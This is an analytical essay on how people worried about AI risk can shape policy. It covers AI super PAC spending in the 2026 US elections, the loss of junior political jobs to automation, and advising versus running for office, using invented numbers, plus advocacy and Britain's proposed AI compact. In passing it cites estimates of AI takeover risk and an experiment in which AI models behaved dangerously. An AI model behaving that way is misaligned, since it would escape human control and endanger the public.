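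Winning a seat also depends heavily on timing. More than 90% of House incumbents who seek another term usually win, so most newcomers need an incumbent to retire. The two best-known 2026 candidates who favor regulating AI, Alex Bores in Manhattan and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, each ran for a seat that one person had held for more than 30 years.

The average winning House campaign spent about $2.8 million in 2022, and the average winning Senate campaign more than $26 million, according to the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets. These figures leave out spending by outside groups. British law limits a parliamentary candidate to about £20,000 in the last weeks of a general election campaign, so money is less of an obstacle there than winning a party's nomination in a seat the party can hold. Turnover in Britain can also be much higher. In 2024, 335 of the 650 MPs were new to the Commons.

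State office takes fewer votes to win. Micah Lasher, who later ran against Bores for Congress, won 53% of the 13,210 votes in his Democratic primary for the New York State Assembly, according to West Side Rag's *Micah Lasher Wins UWS/Morningside Heights State Assembly Democratic Primary*. About 7,000 people therefore nominated him for a seat in the legislature that votes on state AI laws, in a district where the Democratic nominee almost always wins.

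### If the junior jobs disappear

In a typical House office, a staff assistant answers the phones, a legislative correspondent drafts replies to constituents, and a legislative assistant covers several policy areas. People often move up through these jobs in that order. AI can already draft the replies. If offices stop hiring correspondents, they will soon have fewer experienced people to promote, and eventually fewer former aides will run for office or take senior appointments.

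The junior jobs are valuable mostly for what people learn alongside the work. *The US AI policy landscape* warns that congressional interns may spend much of their time on the phone, but still recommends such posts for the contacts, credentials and understanding of how policy gets made. These benefits would be just as useful to trainees if a machine answered the letters, but the office would no longer have a reason to pay for the posts. A single office also has little incentive to train people for their own sake, because many of them will take their skills to another office or a lobbying firm.

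There is little direct evidence that AI has started to close entry routes into politics. The clearest losses of entry routes in 2025 had other causes. In January President Trump froze most federal hiring, and in February he ordered the end of the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which had brought people with graduate degrees into federal agencies since 1977. A later fall in the number of young officials would therefore be very weak evidence of AI's effect. In Congress, the House's drafting office found that demand for some kinds of staff work has been rising.

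Some entry routes don't depend on an office needing the work. Since the 2019 budget, Congress has set aside money to pay interns. Outside organisations such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service pay fellows to work in congressional offices and agencies, so the host saves no money by replacing them with software. 80,000 Hours ranks fellowships among the best ways into policy work, though many require an advanced degree. Fellowships also make entrants dependent on their funders. In 2023 Politico reported concerns that AI fellowships backed by a technology billionaire's philanthropy gave its donors too much influence over Congress.

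Fewer junior jobs would change who fills the seats in Congress but would not leave any empty. If Congress had half as many former aides, about 45 seats would go to people from other backgrounds. The main alternative route, lower elected office, is protected because a city council can't replace a member with AI to save money. Military service and running a business also remain open to people who have never worked in politics. Law is a less secure route, because junior lawyers also do a lot of research and drafting.

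Appointed posts look more vulnerable because most people in White House policy jobs arrive after years in Congress, agencies or think tanks, all of which rely on junior researchers. A president could appoint more executives and academics instead, but fewer of them would know how a department works.

This could worsen the problem of weak officials and strong AI advisers. Someone who has spent years drafting amendments probably has a better chance of noticing a bad one. Nobody seems to have tested whether former aides use advice better than other members do, and the aides who misjudged their own districts' opinions are a reason not to assume they do.

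### The 2026 candidates

Bores and Wiener came to Congress's attention through state laws. Bores, a former computer engineer at the data company Palantir, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to have safety plans. Wiener wrote California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. He then wrote SB 53, a narrower safety law that passed the following year.

Their campaigns drew money from super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, as Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. There were two main networks:

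- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna.
- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards. The AI company Anthropic is a major funder.

Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. The table shows six of the contests they entered.

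| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1m against Bores. Public First: about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| Pelosi's former seat, San Francisco | Public First: more than $3m for Wiener (D) | Wiener won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Two groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $0.27m for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
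| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: $0.26m for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $0.86m for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: $0.59m for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |

The New York race was the most expensive House primary of the year, with more than $40 million in outside money. Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35% in the unofficial count (PoliticsNY, *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler*, 2026). In November, Wiener defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Nancy Pelosi had endorsed to succeed her (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

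The industry side probably spent less than the safety side. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put direct spending by pro-AI groups at a little over $29 million a few days before the election. That would leave most of the $79 million to their opponents, though the two counts may not cover the same groups. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a reported $100 million or so, but Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Smaller safety groups joined in the autumn, including Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million in spending.

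### What decided the races?

Bores's defeat doesn't prove that the industry can punish a legislator who regulates it. Public First spent nearly twice as much helping him as Leading the Future spent attacking him, and Lasher had other advantages. He had been Governor Hochul's policy director, and both she and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. He later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Bores's defeat didn't produce a member of Congress who would leave the industry alone, if that was Leading the Future's goal.

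The advertising may still have made a difference. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom people chose in general elections, but they found that persuasion could work in primaries, where voters can't simply pick their usual party. Bores lost by four points, so a small effect could have mattered, but spending on his side could equally have kept the race close.

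It is just as hard to credit Public First's money for Wiener's victory. He had represented San Francisco in various offices since 2011, and opponents used the donation against him. According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he answered that the group supported him because he had been the first American legislator to pass AI regulation. That is a reasonable explanation for the donation, but it doesn't show what effect the money had on the race.

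Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the November midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres contributed to the Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

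Hashim's view fits the results better. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's candidate in Florida. A large swing to the Democrats would produce that result whatever voters thought about AI. Data centres are a partial exception, because voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have lost Graham some votes. But people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having an opinion on safety tests for AI models.

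Both sides also overstated their records. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Hashim wrote that safety groups "won big" and that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future entered. But Sataua lists Florida's 25th and Montana's 1st among the most competitive races, and Leading the Future spent money in both. The safety groups' largest known spending of the year was in support of Bores.

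Overall win rates are an especially poor guide. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future had partly copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

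Money can influence legislators without changing an election result if they fear becoming the next target. Bores complained that the attack on him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Hashim expects members to be less afraid now that the industry's groups have done badly. Election results would not show either effect, so the best test will be how members vote on AI bills in 2027.

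Wiener will be one of those members, but Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, cautions that his record on AI doesn't guarantee him power over the issue as a newcomer. In Sacramento he could write a bill and steer it through a 40-member senate. In the House he will be one of 435 voting members and part of an unusually large class of new Democrats, and he will need party leaders to give him a useful committee seat. He has said he wants to join a select committee on AI if the Democrats create one.

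## Where can people concerned with AI safety add lasting value?

Someone who wants governments to reduce the risks from AI could aim for one of the few posts that legitimacy norms reserve for humans, advise someone who already holds one, draft rules while AI policy is still new, or campaign from outside government. The reserved posts will probably outlast the other jobs, but they take years to reach and most people who try for them fail. So the best choice depends heavily on when governments will make the important decisions about AI.

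### Running for office

80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* describes politics as "relatively protected from AI-driven displacement" and recommends that people who would be good at it run for office or work on campaigns. The guide's guess is that law and institutions will keep humans at least partly in charge of political decisions.

It also argues that one person can matter a lot in a safe seat, where the party's primary decides who wins. Another Democrat in Scott Wiener's state senate seat would probably have worked on something other than AI safety. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, holds a safe seat in California and has led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, which a typical Republican in his place almost certainly wouldn't have done.

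The guide is less convincing about the odds of winning a seat. It says that six candidates for the California State Assembly had no opponent in the 2024 primary, and that one of them had none in the general election either. But that is only six of the Assembly's 80 seats, and a strong incumbent may run unopposed because nobody else expects to win.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that most campaigns lose. Even a smaller race can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take months or years of full-time work, often unpaid. A winner then needs years to build influence, because committee seats depend on seniority and loyalty to the party's leaders.

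Political appointees don't have to win an election, and 80,000 Hours thinks they tend to have more impact than civil servants because they set strategy. But nearly all of these posts go to supporters of the president's party, and appointees leave when the president does, so their time in the job can be short even if the role stays human indefinitely.

Some people who share these concerns think seeking office is a mistake. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, an AI policy researcher, ran for Congress in Oregon with support from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He lost the Democratic primary with about half as many votes as the winner. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, written afterwards, argues that the movement would achieve more by influencing people who already hold office. One argument for Flynn had been that even a less than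 1% chance of passing a national pandemic plan had an expected value in the trillions of dollars. That kind of estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about how much one new member of Congress could change.

A single defeat is poor evidence either way. *2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics* argues that people should run campaigns to find out which political methods work, perhaps starting with the 2026 midterms, because theorising can't settle the question. Of the movement's prominent candidates in those elections, Wiener won and Alex Bores lost.

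### Working for someone in office

In a 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd recommends a quicker way into government: working for somebody who is skilled at getting policies passed and carried out, such as a member of Congress, and learning that skill from them. He expects the skill to keep its value. He recommends the usual routes into policy only for newcomers who think they can get beyond the entry-level and routine analysis jobs.

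According to this advice, a staff job is partly preparation for later roles. AI may take over much of the work, but the contacts and judgement people gain from the job are still useful in a senior post or a campaign for office.

Advisers also have influence. 80,000 Hours points out that politicians don't have time to become experts on every issue, so they rely on people they like and trust. It also thinks carrying out a policy is often harder than coming up with it, because someone has to settle the details, deal with rival agencies and find wording that holds up.

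The main advantage of congressional staff jobs over elected office is that people can gain influence sooner. Strong staffers can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, and many staff jobs require only a bachelor's degree. A low-level civil service job is usually a worse first step because promotion is slow.

Being in place early helps because opportunities to change policy can open suddenly. When COVID-19 arrived, people who had worked on biosecurity for years became trusted advisers very quickly. Anyone who took up the subject only then was probably too late to have much influence.

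80,000 Hours expects candidates to keep human advisers, partly because campaign work is varied and face to face, and may be among the last kinds of work that AI learns to do. That reason protects advisers' jobs only until AI can do the work.

### Writing rules while they are new

Work exposed to AI may be most valuable shortly before AI takes it over. Todd's point that human bottlenecks gain value holds until AI can do almost everything. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of radiologists. AI is very good at reading scans, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that, and their employment has gone up.

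Another reason for policy analysts to hurry is that governments copy early rules. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, Massachusetts pioneered compulsory vaccination, Florida led on computer crime, and Minnesota shaped data privacy rules across the country. An analyst who helps one state define "frontier AI developer" may be writing the definition that other states use.

The European Union needs similar work. It was due to begin enforcing its code of practice for AI developers in August 2026. Somebody has to work out what its AI Office should ask of companies and whether the companies' own safety thresholds make sense. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, lists both tasks as useful research. CeSIA is helping the AI Office develop tests for whether AI models manipulate people.

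### How long is there?

Todd described three scenarios in the 2026 interview:

- **Fast.** The people at the leading AI companies are right, and AI automates AI research within a couple of years. Much more general AI follows by about 2030, perhaps as early as 2028.
- **Medium.** The same thing happens, but shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
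- **Slow.** Current methods stop working or become too expensive to scale up, and progress levels off, perhaps for several decades.

Todd thinks most people should plan for a date slightly later than the fast scenario implies. Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fast scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Todd replies that a new student can do little by 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much. He thinks young people should therefore lean towards the medium scenario, while established people, who have less influence left to gain, can concentrate on the fast one.

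The factors of 10 and 100 are guesses that illustrate when waiting would be worthwhile. For someone who will have ten times as much influence in ten years, waiting makes sense only if the important choices have at least a 10% chance of still being open then. With 100 times as much influence, a 1% chance would be enough. In practice the chance needs to be higher. Many more people will probably be working on the problem by then, so each will matter less, and most people who set out to become influential in government never do.

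In his 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd still wants people to act with some urgency and advises caution about long training such as a PhD. *The US AI policy landscape* suggests that people who expect the key decisions within three to five years should move into AI work sooner, for example as congressional staff. It adds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy.

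### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. None of the numbers is an estimate of anything real.

Suppose a would-be adviser has a 60% chance of getting a post that is worth 1 unit of influence a year until AI takes over the work after *T* years. The expected value is 0.6 × 1 × *T*, or 0.6*T*. A would-be candidate has a 5% chance of winning a seat worth 5 units a year, and would hold it for ten years starting in year six. That comes to 0.05 × 5 × 10 = 2.5 units. The two are equal when

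*T* = 2.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 4.2 years

If the adviser's job lasts longer than that, advising is better. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Candidate's expected value | How long the adviser's job must last to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.5 | 4.2 years |
| Seat worth 10 units a year | 5.0 | 8.3 years |
| Seat worth 1 unit a year | 0.5 | 10 months |
| 10% chance of winning | 5.0 | 8.3 years |
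| 1% chance of winning | 0.5 | 10 months |
| Decisive choices end after year eight | 0.75 | 15 months |
| Decisive choices end after year five | 0 | Any length of time |

A seat could be worth only 1 unit if its holder mostly approves what AI systems propose. It is worth nothing for this purpose if governments make all the decisive choices within five years, because the winner would take office too late to influence them.

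Even while the seat lasts, the candidate's expected influence is only 0.25 units a year, compared with the adviser's 0.6. Running for office therefore gives more total influence only if AI replaces advisers early and important choices continue for years afterwards. That could happen, since legislatures might spend a decade deciding how to use and restrict AI that already does their research. But AI that can replace an experienced adviser is probably close to the AI that people worry about, so if advisers lost their jobs quickly, the biggest choices would also come early. I think this greatly weakens the case for choosing office because it is safe from automation.

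People can also do both. Someone who advises for four years and then runs for the same seat has an expected value of 2.4 + 2.5 = 4.9 units, if the staff job doesn't reduce their chance of winning. The job may well increase that chance, because they will know more people in the party.

A movement can take more risk than one person. If twenty people run for office, each with an independent 5% chance of winning, there is a 64% chance that at least one wins. Real elections aren't independent, because a national swing can defeat several candidates at once. The nineteen or so who lose may also each have given up a year or more of useful work.

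### Jobs that last and effects that last

The calculation above counts only years in a post. It includes all thirty years of a senator who changes nothing about AI, and it leaves out effects that last after a person leaves. For example, a staff attorney who writes a good safety requirement into a law may lose the job to AI the next year, but the requirement will still bind companies.

Suppose an adviser who gets the post has a one-in-five chance of adding a provision to a law, and the provision is worth half a unit a year for 20 years. That possibility adds an expected 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.2 units, as much as two more years in the job. A legislator can also pass laws that last beyond their time in office, so a full comparison would raise the value of the seat too.

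How long a policy lasts depends partly on its legal form. An executive order can't override an act of Congress, and a new president can quickly reverse a predecessor's policy. For example, Joe Biden's administration broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and Donald Trump rolled those restrictions back in 2025. State laws are easier to pass than federal ones, but Congress can override them. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, and that December the president issued an executive order meant to weaken such laws.

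A law can also stay in force after it stops working. As a warning for AI policy, 80,000 Hours cites the major opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018. They mainly dealt with prescription drugs, but the threat shifted to illegally made fentanyl, and deaths kept rising through 2022. AI changes faster than the drug trade, so a rule that names today's methods of training or testing models could soon miss dangerous models. Drafters could reduce this problem by letting an agency update the technical details.

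Policy mistakes also last, since a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report is to correct. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, worries that acting too early will lock in bad rules, and prefers light regulation for now. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues, by contrast, that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law. That argument will persuade only people who already put the chance near 50%.

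CeSIA's head argues that when officials adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it, nobody in the department can defend the rule once it becomes inconvenient. An adviser who wants a rule to last therefore has to explain the risk behind it to the officials who will still be there later.

### Research or advocacy?

Some campaigners think too many people in AI governance write papers and too few talk to politicians. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites a 2025 estimate from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. CeSIA's head would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher.

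The argument is that governments and companies already know of many sensible measures they haven't adopted. For instance, American law doesn't require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, even though the government's AI plan mentioned such screening. Another paper recommending it would probably change little. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tentatively estimated that a strong international agreement with real enforcement would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 19%. Most of that reduction would depend on political will.

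Few officials seem to have thought much about the worst risks. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised loss of control and fewer than 1% raised human extinction or anything comparable. CeSIA's head therefore recommends responding to consultations, where a submission about these risks takes little effort and stands out.

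Direct lobbying has had some success. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign, which covers binding regulation and the risk of extinction. In Canada, a single ControlAI campaigner, Samuel Buteau, brought together MPs from several parties and triggered parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But supporting a campaign is much easier for a legislator than voting for a controversial bill, and Britain still has no dedicated AI law.

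Advocacy also takes patience. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A half-hour meeting with a minister's busy chief of staff may do no better, so CeSIA's head recommends repeated contact and finding independent people who will make the same case. This favours advocates who can stay in one place for several years.

The choice between advocacy and research depends on whether the next advocate would achieve more than the next researcher, which the ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't settle. Some advocacy also depends on new research. For example, CeSIA's head uses one experiment, in which AI models behaved dangerously, in every presentation to policymakers. The estimate and the essay both come from people who run advocacy organisations and would benefit if donors agreed with them, as CeSIA's head acknowledges.

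AI may strengthen the case for advocacy over time. CeSIA's head expects AI to speed up research much more than agreement between people. The experiments in which AI argued better than champion debaters suggest that AI could take over written persuasion too, but they didn't test persuasion that relies on long relationships with officials.

Some organisers want a much broader movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead people to care about loss of control. The audience is large, since an NBC News poll found that American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. AI safety groups have long feared that such a coalition would drop catastrophic risks from its bills. An organiser could reduce that danger by getting allies to agree on specific demands before bargaining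 starts.

### Deciding which acts need a human

People concerned with AI safety could also help write the rules that reserve decisions for humans. AI could take over the drafting, but a good rule could protect human decisions long after its drafter has left.

A possible opening came on 30 November 2026, when Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and hopes to reach the agreement there. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), its core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham proposed four guardrails:

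- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these specifies which official acts need a human. A government could meet the first guardrail's standard for keeping a system fully under control and still let that system decide every benefit claim or write every ministerial order. The Compact would need another commitment to cover this, such as informed human approval of every criminal charge.

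There isn't much time to propose a standard, because the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement doesn't invite public comment, so outsiders will probably have to go through the institute, sympathetic MPs or other G20 governments. Burnham is also setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and its members will need advisers.

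Even a successful Compact might have little legal force, because G20 declarations don't bind members as a treaty does. A British statute would be stronger, but the government wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Maggy Krell's proposed amendment to California's constitution still needs a workable test for when AI has replaced a human decision. A lawyer who devised such a test could have more lasting influence than many elected officials, particularly if other states copied the test.

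### Personal fit and what would happen anyway

A person who hates fundraising will probably make a poor candidate, even if the calculation favors running. 80,000 Hours says that electoral work suits adaptable people who communicate well and can tolerate low pay and insecurity. It also warns that people who spend years inside a party can gradually come to care more about the party winning than about the issue that brought them in. Advocacy suits people who enjoy building coalitions, while think tank research may suit those who prefer long projects. Most federal jobs and many elected offices are open only to US citizens.

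Interests can change, though. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to continue, but moved into evidence-based policy and then AI ethics. She went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd used her story in the 80,000 Hours interview to argue that people can become interested in work they didn't expect to like, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

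The value of a job also depends on who would do it otherwise. In the invented example, we should subtract from the seat's 5 units a year the good that whoever would win instead would do. If that rival would do four-fifths as much good, only 1 unit a year is left, and ten months of advising would match it. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in New York, may differ little from him on AI regulation. 80,000 Hours tells its readers that they would probably make better officials than the people they would replace, but offers little evidence for this beyond the readers' interest in global problems. The same correction applies to advisers, since a popular congressional office may have many good applicants for each job.

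The work a person would give up matters just as much. Todd said that METR, a research group that measures how close AI is to automating AI research, had described having about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff to do one or two of them in the next quarter. A skilled researcher who left such a group to run for Congress would give up work that few others can do, in exchange for a small chance of winning a seat.
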